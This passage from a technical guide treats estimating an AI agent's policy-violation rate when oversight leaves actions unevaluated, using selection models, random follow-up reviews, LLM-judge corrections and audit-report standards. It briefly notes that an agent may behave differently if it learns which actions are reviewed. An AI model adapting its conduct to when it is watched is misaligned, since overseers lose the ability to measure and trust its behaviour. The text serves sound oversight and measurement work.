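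Here s* is the evaluator's unobserved readiness to judge the action. X contains the recorded features, and Z is a variable that affects the chance of a verdict but not the outcome. The coefficients γ, δ and β measure how strongly each feature matters. The terms u and ε stand for everything unrecorded, and the model assumes they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. This differs from Meng's correlation, which concerns the verdicts and violations themselves.

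If the variance of u is set to 1, the average outcome among judged actions is

Xβ + ρ × σ × λ(Xγ + Zδ)

where σ is the standard deviation of ε, and λ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point divided by the area to its left. The term after Xβ is the bias from selection. It is zero if ρ is zero, and it is largest for actions that were unlikely to get a verdict. An analyst can estimate the first equation, calculate λ for each judged action and include it as an extra variable when estimating the second equation.

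Compliance is a yes-or-no outcome, so the second equation needs a different form:

v* = Xβ + ε, with a violation if v* > 0

The analyst sets the variance of ε to 1 as well and estimates both equations together, choosing the coefficients and the ρ that make the observed verdicts most likely. A negative ρ means that unrecorded features that make an action more likely to be a violation also make it less likely to receive a verdict.

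The table shows this model's results on the example log with different values of ρ for the high-stakes actions, assuming that the routine verdicts are missing at random.

| ρ | Hidden high-stakes violations | Violation rate, whole log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 496 | 1.4% |
| −0.25 | About 1,000 | 1.9% |
| −0.5 | About 2,000 | 2.9% |
| −0.75 | About 3,800 | 4.7% |

All four rows fit the counts in the log equally well. If the log records other features, software may return an estimate of ρ even without a Z, but that estimate comes entirely from the assumed shape of the equations.

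### Why the model needs a separate cause of missing verdicts

A useful Z changes the chance of a verdict without changing the agent's behaviour. For example, Z could be the evaluator assigned to each action, if the operator divides the 20,000 high-stakes actions at random between two evaluators and one abstains more often than the other.

| | Cautious evaluator | Bold evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Actions received | 10,000 | 10,000 |
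| Verdicts | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Violations found | 242 | 502 |
| Violation rate among verdicts | 4.8% | 7.2% |

Both evaluators received equally risky actions. If their verdicts were missing at random, their violation rates would be about equal, but the rates differ by more than five standard errors. The evaluator that skipped fewer actions gave 2,000 more verdicts and found 260 more violations. That is a rate of 13% among the extra verdicts, which suggests that harder actions are more likely to be violations.

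The bold evaluator still skipped 3,000 actions, and the comparison doesn't show how many of those were violations. If 13% were, the rate for all high-stakes actions would be 8.9%. If the violation rate kept rising in a straight line as the actions got harder, about 19% of the skipped actions would be violations, and the overall rate would be 10.7%. Heckman's assumption of a normal distribution implies that 28% were violations, for an overall rate of 13.5%. This figure is correct, but only because the invented numbers follow a normal curve. Without any such assumption, the overall rate could be anywhere from 5% to 35%.

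### Refusals in HIV surveys

Public-health researchers have used Heckman's model to estimate how common HIV is when many people refuse a test. Bärnighausen, Bor and colleagues (2011) produced this kind of estimate in *Correcting HIV prevalence estimates for survey nonparticipation using Heckman-type selection models*. Little and colleagues describe one for Zambian men, 28% of whom did not take part in testing.

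Their Z was mainly the interviewer's identity, since an interviewer's skill at persuading people to take an HIV test can't affect whether those people have HIV. They also used whether the visit took place on the first day of fieldwork in an area.

Imputation left the estimate of HIV prevalence among men at about 12%, the same as among those who took the test. The selection model raised it to 21%, with a ρ of −0.75. For women, there was no clear correlation between having HIV and refusing the test. Bärnighausen and colleagues concluded that surveys with many refusals should routinely use selection models.

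*Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models* (Clark and Houle, 2014) repeated the analysis independently and found 20.1% for Zambian men. For men in Zimbabwe, the model raised the estimate only from 14.8% to 15.1%, so its corrections are not always large. Because the replication used the same interviewers and a similar model, it confirms the calculation but does not test the model's assumptions.

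Geneletti, Mason and Best (2011), in *Adjusting for selection effects in epidemiologic studies*, object that the estimate of ρ depends completely on the choice of Z and on the assumed distributions. They argue that any correction for refusals is a sensitivity analysis, and that researchers should report results from several plausible models.

Later work supports that caution. The earlier model estimated a separate effect for each interviewer and had to pool interviewers with fewer than 50 interviews. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* (McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues, 2015) instead treated the interviewers' effects as draws from a common distribution, and the estimate for Zambian men fell to 16.3%.

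The usual formula for the confidence interval, which ignores uncertainty about ρ, gave 15.3%–17.3%. Resampling the survey and re-estimating ρ each time widened the interval to 11.0%–18.4%, which includes the unadjusted estimate of 12.1%. McGovern and colleagues conclude that statistical correction is difficult when many people refuse, and that survey teams should try to raise participation.

Their paper also gives reason to doubt Z. Little and colleagues describe the interviewers as randomly assigned, but survey organisers sent them to particular regions and tended to match them to respondents by sex and language. The method therefore relies on the assignment being as good as random once the analyst accounts for region, sex and language.

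*Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* (Palma, Marra and colleagues, 2022) compared methods in surveys from seven African countries. For the selection model, it tried 19 forms of dependence between testing and HIV status, including the normal one, and used the form that fitted best. The table shows the estimates for men in four of the countries.

| Men | Tested only | Weighting | Multiple imputation | Selection model | Worst-case range |
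|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 3.3% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 2.7% to 20.1% |
| Malawi | 8.2% | 8.9% | 16.5% | 9.2% | 5.9% to 34.8% |
| Lesotho | 19.7% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 24.3% | 14.9% to 39.1% |
| Eswatini | 19.9% | 19.9% | 18.9% | 20.8% | 15.7% to 37.0% |

In Malawi, weighting and imputation give estimates that differ by nearly a factor of two, although both methods assume that results are missing at random. In Tanzania, some forms of dependence give estimates of around 4% to 5%, and others give 6% to 8%. The models with the higher estimates fitted the data better, but they imply that about a third of the men who did not take part had HIV, compared with under 4% of those who did. Palma and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model is wrong. They also note that nobody can test whether interviewer identity is unrelated to HIV status, and it might not be, because organisers might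 send their best interviewers to difficult areas. They recommend assigning interviewers at random.

A second Z provides a partial check. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) used both interviewer identity and a food voucher that interviewers handed out late in a survey in rural South Africa. Among women, 58% of those given the voucher agreed to an HIV test, compared with 42% of the others. The selection model estimated HIV prevalence among women at 37% using interviewer identity and 39% using the voucher, while imputation gave 28%. For men, the two selection-model estimates were 21% and 33%, both with wide intervals. The agreement between the two estimates for women makes that result more credible, though the organisers had not randomised the voucher either.

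### Random assignment of evaluators

Research on selective labels uses the same idea when several people make the decisions that determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A defendant whom one judge detains might have gone free under a more lenient judge, for example. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of the decision-maker as an instrumental variable, the economists' term for a Z of this kind. It must satisfy three conditions:

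- Decision-makers differ in how often they allow an outcome to be recorded.
- Their assignment is unrelated to the true outcome and to unrecorded features of the case.
- The decision-maker affects only whether the outcome is recorded, not what the record shows.

These conditions alone give only a range. To get an exact answer, Chen, Li and Mao add an assumption about the unrecorded features. The features that determine how much the choice of decision-maker matters must not also predict the outcome. With two evaluators, their formula becomes

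violation rate = difference in violations found ÷ difference in verdicts given

where both differences are shares of the actions received. For the cautious and bold evaluators, this is (5.02% − 2.42%) ÷ (70% − 50%), or 13%. The true rate is 13.5%.

The formula assumes that the actions only the bold evaluator judged are typical of all high-stakes actions. This happens to be nearly true at coverage of 50% and 70%. If the evaluators had judged 80% and 90%, the actions only the bold one judged would have been harder than average, and the formula would have given about 25%. Chen, Li and Mao call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong, and they also derive ranges that don't need the extra assumption.

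The third condition is harder to meet in oversight than in bail or HIV surveys. In an HIV survey, the interviewer persuades someone to take a blood test but doesn't determine the result, whereas an evaluator decides both whether to give a verdict and what the verdict is. If the bold evaluator finds more violations because it is better at recognising them, or because it raises more false alarms, anyone using the formula will mistake the difference for evidence about skipped actions.

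An operator could avoid this by using one evaluator and randomly varying only how readily it abstains. For example, it could give human reviewers a one-hour deadline for some randomly chosen actions and a four-hour deadline for others, or vary a classifier's confidence threshold. The operator would still need to check that verdicts remained accurate under each setting, since reviewers might guess more often under time pressure. The setting must also be hidden from the agent, which may otherwise behave differently.

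### When a correction adds false precision

The weighted estimate of 1.4% for the example log has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 1.5%, which excludes the true rate of 2.9%. The interval measures only chance variation in the verdicts. The worst-case range is about 55 times as wide, almost entirely because it drops the missing-at-random assumption.

Before using weighting or imputation, an analyst can ask why each verdict is missing and whether the log records that reason. If verdicts are missing because a server failed at a known time, the log has the needed information and the correction is probably sound. If reviewers ran out of time for difficult cases, the correction works only if the log recorded how difficult each case looked on arrival. Without that information, the corrected rate of 1.4% is still a better starting point than the reported 1.0%, because it removes the error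 caused by the uneven mix of action types. But it belongs in a sensitivity analysis, as the estimate that assumes skipped actions are no worse than similar judged ones.

The largest weights show where the correction relies on very few verdicts. If one action stands for hundreds, the analyst should report that kind of action separately, with its own range. Comparing weighting with imputation also helps because a large disagreement, as in Malawi, means that at least one model is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that the models are right, since the two methods agree exactly in the example log and both are wrong.

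A selection model is worth fitting when random variation, such as randomly assigned deadlines, has changed coverage substantially. The analyst can then fit the model under several distributions and, where possible, with a second Z. If the estimates vary widely, their spread is more informative than the confidence interval around any one of them. Without a credible Z, each value of ρ is an assumption, and publishing the result for one value as a corrected rate would be misleading.

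In their work on the accuracy and fairness of algorithms, Liu and colleagues use weighting to reach an exact answer only when outcomes are missing at random and every kind of case has some chance of being recorded. When they place no restriction on how outcomes go missing, they report the set of answers that the data allow.

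## Random follow-up of unevaluated actions

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a method for surveys in which many people don't reply. Researchers mail a cheap questionnaire to the whole sample, then send interviewers to some of the non-respondents, chosen at random. Each interviewed person's answers count for several non-respondents. Statisticians call this two-phase or double sampling, and survey organisations still use it. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random half of non-respondents in early 2024.

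An operator can treat an oversight log the same way, with the usual evaluator in place of the questionnaire and careful review in place of the interview. Suppose the operator of the example log draws 400 of the 10,000 unevaluated actions at random, and reviewers find that 80 are violations.

1. The violation rate in the sample is 20%, so about 2,000 of the 10,000 unevaluated actions are violations.
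2. Adding the 900 violations that oversight had already found gives 2,900, or 2.9% of the log.
3. The standard error of the 20% is 2 percentage points. Unevaluated actions are a tenth of the log, so this adds only 0.2 points of uncertainty to the overall rate. The 95% interval is about 2.5% to 3.3%.

Without the follow-up, the worst-case range was 0.9% to 10.9%. Weighting by action type gave 1.4%, but this required assuming that verdicts were missing at random. Choosing the 400 actions by lottery makes that assumption unnecessary, because they differ from the other 9,600 only by chance, even in features that nobody recorded. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) proposes the same design for health records whose outcomes are missing not at random, where a sensitivity analysis is often the only alternative.

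Each of the 400 actions represents 25 unevaluated ones, so it must count 25 times. Pooling all 90,400 verdicts without these weights gives 1.1%, which barely corrects the reported 1.0%.

Sampling only the unevaluated actions also requires fewer reviews. A random sample of the whole log would need about 7,000 reviews to give an estimate as precise as the one from these 400, because most of the sampled actions would already have verdicts. However, reviewing the larger sample would also reveal mistakes in those verdicts, which reviewing only unevaluated actions can't.

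The method fails if reviewers swap a difficult case for an easier one, since the sample is then no longer random. It also misses actions that were never logged, because reviewers can only sample from the log.

### Patients lost to follow-up

HIV programmes in Africa have used this method to estimate how many of their patients die. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) covers 8,977 adults at two clinics in western Kenya, 3,624 of whom counted as dropouts because they had missed visits. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of the dropouts and found out whether the patient was alive in 621 cases.

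| Method | Estimated deaths within a year of enrolment |
|---|---|
| Deaths known from routine follow-up | 1.7% |
| All known deaths, without weighting | 2.8% |
| Separate survival estimates for dropouts and others, weighted by group size | 9.2% |
| Weighted death rates over time | 9.9% |

Yiannoutsos and colleagues consider only the last method unbiased, provided that the traced patients are a random sample. Tracing raised the estimate almost sixfold, mostly because of the weighting. About 20% of dropouts died within a year, compared with about 2% of other patients, but without weights the 621 traced patients can't represent all 3,624 dropouts.

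The traced patients were not a true random sample. Outreach workers gave priority to people who had recently started treatment, and they failed to establish what had happened to nearly half of those they looked for. Yiannoutsos and colleagues cite research from Côte d'Ivoire in which estimated one-year mortality was 10.5% when researchers had accounted for 59% of dropouts, 12.9% at 64% and 19.6% at 81%. The patients who were hardest to find therefore seem to have been the most likely to have died.

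A later study in Zambia, *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018), covered 165,464 patients, of whom 28,111 were lost to follow-up. The researchers traced a random sample of 2,892 of the lost patients and found out, for 75% of the sample, whether the patient was alive. Including these results raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%, with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 8.4%.

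The Zambian team ranked the patients in random order and released the list to each clinic in blocks of 25. An operator could give reviewers unevaluated actions the same way. If the money ran out after 300 of the 400 actions, the completed blocks would still be a random sample, whereas reviewers with the full list might have started with the easy cases.

### Cases that reviewers can't resolve

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that interviewers would get an answer from everyone in the second phase. Reviewers of agent actions won't always be able to reach a verdict, since some actions lack one because the evidence is poor.

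Suppose reviewers can't decide whether 40 of the 400 actions in the follow-up were violations, and they find that 72 of the other 360 were. If all 40 complied, 18% of the sample were violations and the violation rate for the whole log is 2.7%. If all 40 were violations, those figures rise to 28% and 3.7%. The overall rate is therefore between 2.7% and 3.7% before sampling error, or between about 2.4% and 4.1% with 95% margins. Leaving out the 40 would give 2.9% again, but this requires assuming that the undecided actions resemble the decided ones.

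Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) worked out this combination of follow-up and worst-case bounds for randomised experiments in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*. They found that a larger sample reduces the sampling error, but only a higher response rate in the follow-up narrows the range between the bounds. If the operator reviewed 4,000 actions and a tenth remained undecided, the range, ignoring sampling error, would still be 2.7% to 3.7%. If more thorough work on the original 400 left only 20 undecided, with 76 violations among the rest, the range would be 2.8% to 3.3%.

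It can therefore be better to investigate fewer actions more thoroughly. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in which the researchers drew a second sample of 1,300 people who had not replied. They offered money and a shorter questionnaire, and more than 90% responded, compared with 27% and 39% in the two states they had first surveyed. An operator could similarly ask reviewers only whether an action broke the policy, and not about severity or cause.

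A range can still be enough to answer the question. The operator's 98% compliance target allows a violation rate of at most 2%, so the operator misses the target even at the lowest figure of 2.4%. The Kenyan result also holds across a rough range. If the patients whom the outreach workers looked for were typical of dropouts, overall mortality would be about 6% if everyone they failed to find had survived, and about 24% if all of them had died. Even 6% is more than three times the figure from routine follow-up.

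### Combining model verdicts with random reviews

An operator may also have a model judge's verdict on every action, including hard actions on which the verdict is unreliable. Random reviews can correct these verdicts. Ameur and colleagues do this with an augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator. They use it for agents' success rates, but it works in the same way for violations. The estimate is the average, over all actions, of

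m(X) + (R ÷ φ(X)) × (V − m(X))

- **X** is what the operator knows before the review, including the model judge's verdict.
- **m(X)** is the predicted chance that the action is a violation.
- **R** is 1 if the lottery picks the action for review and 0 otherwise.
- **φ(X)** is the action's chance of being picked, which the operator sets.
- **V** is 1 if the reviewers find a violation and 0 if they don't, so V − m(X) is the error of the prediction.

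The formula has the same form as the doubly robust estimate, but the operator knows φ(X) and doesn't have to estimate it. An action with a 4% chance of review counts 25 times if the lottery picks it and not at all otherwise, so R ÷ φ(X) averages 1. So the two m(X) terms cancel on average and leave V, even if the prediction is bad.

The correction works only if the prediction for an action doesn't use that action's own review. Otherwise, a flexible model could reproduce the review results exactly, and the correction would shrink to zero. Ameur and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model fitted to the others.

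The table shows the method applied to the 10,000 unevaluated actions in the example log, using the two judges from the earlier forced-verdict examples. One catches 40% of violations and raises no false alarms, while the other flags 40% of all actions at random. The prediction m(X) is the judge's verdict, and reviewers check the same 400 actions as before.

| | Judge with some skill | Judge that guesses |
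|---|---|---|
| Actions flagged, out of 10,000 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Missed violations in the sample | 48 | 48 |
| False alarms in the sample | 0 | 128 |
| Correction (25 × missed violations minus false alarms) | +1,200 | −2,000 |
| Corrected number of violations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 95% margin for the whole log | ±0.32 points | ±0.62 points |

Both estimates are right, but their precision depends on the quality of the judge. Without any judge, the margin is 0.39 points. The first judge narrows it even though it misses most violations, and the second widens it. A model fitted to the reviews would prevent this widening, because it would learn that the second judge's guesses carry no information and predict about 20% for every action. In the simulations that Chen and colleagues ran on noisy model judges, a fitted prediction also did better than the raw verdict. They also proved that, in large samples,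 correcting the raw verdicts with random labels is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Ameur and colleagues tested the estimator on four simulated agents, repeating the test 250 times. They compared it with a fixed correction that used one sensitivity and one specificity for every agent.

| | Fixed correction | Random reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bias for any agent | 0.245 | Under 0.003 |
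| Share of 95% intervals containing the true rate | 1.6% | 93.9% to 95.0% |

A bias of 0.245 means the estimated success rate was off by 24.5 percentage points on average. The fixed correction used the judge's exact average error rates from calibration, so the bias arose only because those rates didn't hold for the new agents. The correction never ranked all four agents correctly.

In the simulation with 48 categories of runs described earlier, labelling a random 12% of the new agent's runs kept the average error to about 2 percentage points. Using separate error rates for each category gave an average error of 18.8 points with 600 calibration labels and 7.7 points with 4,800.

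These results come from semi-synthetic data and simulations, and Ameur and colleagues say the method still needs testing on real agents with live model judges. The estimates are unbiased because of the random selection, however realistic the simulations are. But the size of the method's advantage does depend on their realism, because a fixed correction would do much better if the judge's error rates hardly varied between agents. The proof also assumes that the experts' labels are correct. If reviewers disagree about what the policy means, as Im's annotators did on about a quarter of conversations, random selection doesn't settle who is right.

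### Checking results before the reviews are finished

Operators often look at the results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid for this. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at one planned look, and each further look increases the chance that at least one interval misses it.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 episodes (runs of an agent on a task) and recalculated the interval after each episode. In only 53.5% of the streams did the ordinary intervals contain the true rate every time. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals built for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%.

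To test each candidate rate, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, as each result arrives, that the true rate is different. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The analyst therefore rules out a candidate once its stake reaches 20, and the interval contains the candidates that remain. In the simulations, these intervals were wider on average than ordinary ones at the final look, so an ordinary interval is better for an operator who will look only once.

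Ameur and colleagues' guarantee requires an agent that doesn't change and tasks that arrive independently, so it doesn't cover random draws without replacement from a small fixed list. *RiLACS* (2021) describes a method for that case from election auditing, in which auditors draw ballots one at a time and certify the result as soon as the whole confidence interval supports it. The operator of the example log could similarly draw unevaluated actions until the interval for their violation rate lay entirely above or below 11%, the rate at which the log misses its 98% target.

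*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) extends the approach to transactions of different sizes. The auditor estimates what fraction of the money is misstated and stops when the interval around that estimate is narrow enough. An operator worried about large transfers could use the same method to estimate the share of money that moved in violation of the policy.

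### Which actions to review

Giving every unevaluated action the same chance of review is simple, but an operator can sometimes learn more by reviewing some kinds more often. Reviews are most informative where the answer is hardest to predict. Ameur and colleagues therefore set

chance of review = λ × √(m(X) × (1 − m(X)))

where λ is chosen to fit the budget, and then raise any chance that falls below a fixed minimum. With λ at 0.1 and a minimum of 2%, an action with a 50% predicted chance of being a violation has a 5% chance of review. At a predicted 10%, the chance of review is 3%. At a predicted 1%, the formula gives only 1%, so the minimum applies.

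A minimum selection probability ensures that even actions predicted to be safe are sometimes reviewed. Without it, the follow-up could miss violations that were wrongly predicted to be safe. A minimum of 2% also means that no reviewed action counts as more than 50 actions in the estimate, which limits the effect of any single finding.

This rule is based only on statistical precision. An operator who cares more about a mistaken deletion than a mistaken file edit can further raise the chance that deletions are followed up. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the analyst bases the weights on the actual chances.

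The best allocation of reviews is often only slightly more precise than an even lottery. In the example log, the best split of 400 reviews would be about 30 routine actions and 370 high-stakes ones, compared with roughly 80 and 320 in an even lottery. This would reduce the number of reviews needed by only about 50. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, an even lottery had 7.7% more variance than the ideal allocation. Learning the allocation from a first round of reviews brought almost no improvement with 20,000 episodes, and getting most of the gain took several hundred thousand.

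A bad allocation can more than double the number of human reviews needed. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives an example with 1,000 items in two equal groups, where a model's ratings predict human ratings well in one group and poorly in the other. To match the precision of 200 human ratings without a model, the best plan needs 94 human reviews, with 33 in the well-predicted group and 61 in the other. Reviewing 150 items in the well-predicted group and 45 in the other gives the same precision but takes 195 reviews. By Kim's formula, giving every item the same chance of review would take about 101. An operator who isn't sure which actions are hard to predict therefore loses little by sampling them all at the same rate.

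The choice matters more when violations are rare and a risk score can point to them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine groups with risk scores:

1. Divide the actions into groups, such as types of action, and give each group reviews in proportion to its size.
2. Within each group, draw actions with high risk scores more often.
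3. Weight each violation by its chance under an even lottery divided by its actual chance.
4. Average the weighted results within each group, then combine the groups according to size.

In the example log, 40 of the 2,000 unevaluated routine actions are violations. Suppose a score marks 400 of the 2,000 as suspicious, including 32 of the violations, and the operator reviews 200 randomly chosen suspicious actions and 200 randomly chosen others. Reviewers would typically find 16 violations among the suspicious actions, each counting as two because half of those actions were reviewed, and one among the others, counting as eight because one in eight was reviewed. The estimate is then 16 × 2 + 1 × 8 = 40. Its typical error is about a fifth smaller than if all 2,000 actions had the same chance of review, but finding one more violation among the other actions would raise the estimate to 48.

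Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method by estimating the error rates of ordinary classifiers on six datasets. For a classifier that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, 100 labels gave an estimate with this method about as accurate as nearly 900 labels would with random sampling. For two classifiers that were wrong about 19% of the time, the method was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as efficient as random sampling in the main comparisons.

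Those tests mostly used the classifier's own uncertainty as the risk score, which is a natural predictor of its mistakes. An agent's violations may have no comparable predictor. If the score is badly wrong, the method can estimate less accurately than sampling all actions with equal probability, because the few violations found among low-scoring actions get very large weights.

### Sample sizes for rare violations

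The 400 reviews were enough because violations were common among the unevaluated actions. The table shows how many random reviews an operator needs when violations are rarer and the pool is large.

| Violation rate in the pool | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Reviews for a 95% margin of half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 62 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,522 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15,351 |
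| 0.01% | 29,956 | 153,649 |

At a rate of 1%, for example, 1,522 reviews give an estimate of about 1% plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. The middle column also shows that if an operator finds no violations in 299 random reviews, the rate in the pool is probably below 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of reviews.

How precisely an operator needs to estimate the violation rate among unevaluated actions depends on the share of actions that were evaluated. If only 0.1% of actions are unevaluated, an error of 5 percentage points in their violation rate changes the overall rate by 0.005 points. In the earlier illustration based on OpenAI's monitoring, about 20,000 runs were unmonitored, and a 5% rate of misbehaviour among them would have doubled the number of known cases. Finding no misbehaviour in about 60 randomly chosen unmonitored runs would make a rate that high unlikely,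 provided that someone could list the runs and recover their records.

Checking the evaluated actions for wrong verdicts takes far more work. The example log has 89,100 compliant verdicts, so even if 299 reviews found no wrong verdicts, that result would still be consistent with nearly 900 missed violations, enough to add 0.9 points to the violation rate. Lowering that limit to about 90 would take 2,995 reviews, again with no wrong verdicts found.

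### Lost context, privacy and cost

Two-phase sampling assumes that a late check gives the same answer as an earlier one would have. Coppock and colleagues call this outcome stability, and note that it can fail when researchers wait too long or ask in a different way. A reviewer working from an oversight log might check a transfer three weeks later, when the invoice has disappeared or someone has added the recipient to the approved supplier list. The policy may also have changed, so the reviewer needs the version that applied when the transfer was made.

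An operator can reduce this problem by choosing the random sample as actions happen. In the example log, the system could pick 4% of all actions at random, about 4,000, and save the full evidence for each. Roughly 400 of these would have no verdict, and reviewers would judge only those. As with randomised deadlines, the operator must hide the selection from the agent.

The full evidence for an action often includes customers' messages, employees' files or medical details, and some contracts forbid people outside the customer's company from reading them. A random sample can't represent actions that nobody is allowed to review. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 unevaluated actions are off limits and 20% of the other 8,000 are violations. The violation rate for the whole log is then between 2.5% and 4.5%, before sampling error, depending on how many of the 2,000 are violations. Reviewing only the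 actions of customers who give permission would produce a single figure, but it would again require an assumption about the other customers.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of a human judgement at $5 and a model's at $0.01 or less. At $5 each, 400 human reviews would cost $2,000, and reviewing all 10,000 unevaluated actions would cost $50,000. Investigating a disputed transfer probably costs more than $5. If each case took half an hour, 400 would take 200 hours and all 10,000 would take 5,000 hours.

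The operator also has to repeat the sampling each month, because last month's sample doesn't cover the actions the evaluator skips this month. In the earlier example of a misleading trend, the reported violation rate fell to 0.7% in the second month while the true rate stayed at 2.9%. A new random sample of 400 from that month's 20,000 unevaluated actions would typically find about 47 violations. The estimated overall rate would again be about 2.9%, with a margin of 0.6 points, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

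## What an audit report should state

If an operator publishes only the 99.0% compliance rate for the example log, readers can't tell whether oversight checked every action or skipped the riskiest ones. Patients who drop out of medical trials create a similar problem, so trial reports usually include a flow diagram. It shows how many people the researchers assessed, how many they excluded and why, how many started each treatment, how many they lost track of and how many they included in the final analysis. These numbers have to add up, so readers can trace every patient through the trial.

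### A count for every action

An operator can account for an agent's actions in the same way. The blocked actions and the reasons for missing verdicts in the table below are invented, like the rest of the example log.

| | Routine | High-stakes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the agent | 80,100 | 20,500 | 100,600 |
| Blocked: evaluator found a violation | 20 | 430 | 450 |
| Blocked: check failed | 80 | 70 | 150 |
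| Carried out | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| No verdict: exempt by rule | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| No verdict: check failed but the action ran | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
| No verdict: evaluator abstained | 250 | 4,300 | 4,550 |
| No verdict: human review expired | 50 | 2,800 | 2,850 |
| Evaluated | 78,000 | 12,000 | 90,000 |
| Judged compliant | 77,844 | 11,256 | 89,100 |
| Judged violations | 156 | 744 | 900 |

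The operator would list requests that the agent declined separately.

The reasons for missing verdicts help readers judge how much the gaps matter. Abstentions and expired reviews account for 7,100 of the 8,000 unevaluated high-stakes actions, and both tend to occur in hard cases. The table also needs a row for verdicts that are missing for reasons the operator doesn't know, and a large number in that row would itself be a finding.

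The total at the top is the hardest number to verify because it comes from the operator's own log. Financial auditors face the same difficulty. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling for public companies, an auditor can't look for omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor might check whether each shipment in the shipping documents appears in the accounts.

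An agent's auditor could randomly choose 200 outbound transfers from the bank's list and look for each one in the oversight log. If the log contained 196 of them, the report should state that about 2% of transfers appear to be missing from the log.

### Rates, ranges and follow-up results

A second table can give the results for each risk group. The follow-up figures come from the random sample of 400 unevaluated actions. The sample's split between the two groups is typical of what would result if every unevaluated action had the same chance of being selected.

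| | Routine | High-stakes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 97.5% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Reported compliance rate | 99.8% | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Worst-case range | 97.3% to 99.8% | 56.3% to 96.3% | 89.1% to 99.1% |
| Tipping point for a 98% target | 72% | Target already missed | 11% |
| Unevaluated actions reviewed at random | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Violations among them | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Estimated compliance rate | 99.7% | 86.5% | 97.1% |
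| 95% interval | 99.6% to 99.8% | 84.6% to 88.4% | 96.7% to 97.5% |

The high-stakes group has no tipping point because the 744 violations already found are 3.7% of its actions, above the 2% target. The operator therefore needs to state in advance whether the target applies to the whole log or to each group.

The first four rows need no extra reviews, so an operator that can't run a random follow-up can still publish them. A one-sentence report could say that oversight judged 90% of the agent's actions, that 99.0% of those complied, and that the estimated overall rate is about 97.1% when a random check of the rest is included.

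The report also has to state whether an action is a tool call or a session, which version of the policy applied, and who sorted the actions into risk groups. If the operator can change the groups after seeing the verdicts, it can make high-stakes coverage look better. For example, moving 5,000 unevaluated high-stakes actions into the routine group would raise high-stakes coverage from 60% to 80%, while routine coverage would fall only from 97.5% to 91.8%.

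Both tables also depend on the verdicts being correct, so a report should give the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, the number of cases used to calculate each, and how the operator chose those cases. For the follow-up, it should state how many of the 400 actions the reviewers couldn't reach a verdict on.

### When an auditor can't examine an item

Financial auditors have a fixed rule for missing evidence. To test a control, such as a requirement that a manager approve each payment, an auditor selects some payments and looks for the approvals. If the auditor can't apply the planned test or a suitable alternative to an item, the international standard ISA 530 counts the item as a failure. The standard's example is an item whose documents have been lost. The UK version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), states that the auditor "shall treat that item as a deviation from the prescribed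 control". Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, has the same rule.

The American rule, AS 2315, leaves slightly more room for judgement. When auditors cannot test selected items, they consider why and should "ordinarily consider those selected items to be deviations".

Neither rule means that every item without a result is a failure. Under ISA 530, an auditor who selects a properly voided cheque examines another one instead. A blocked transfer is like the voided cheque because no money moved, whereas an unevaluated transfer is like a payment whose documents are missing.

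The two standards differ more when auditors test amounts of money. ISA 530 requires the auditor to treat an item that can't be examined as a misstatement. The PCAOB standard requires the auditor to first work out whether counting all such items as misstated would change the conclusion. The auditor can leave them unexamined if it wouldn't, but should otherwise consider other ways of getting the evidence. The auditor must also consider whether the reasons for the missing evidence affect the assessment of fraud risk or cast doubt on management's integrity.

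The same test works for an oversight log. The example log meets an 85% target even in the worst case, so the operator would need more evidence only for a stricter target, such as 98%.

Counting missing evidence as failure makes sense because the organisation under audit usually keeps the records. If auditors ignored items with missing documents, a company could improve its results by losing the files that show failures. The rule also gives honest companies a reason to keep better records.

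In a test of controls, a missing document may itself be the failure the auditor is looking for. A payment without a recorded approval breaks a rule requiring recorded approvals. The PCAOB notes that such a payment may still be properly authorised and recorded, and that errors in the accounts are usually less common than deviations from the controls meant to prevent them.

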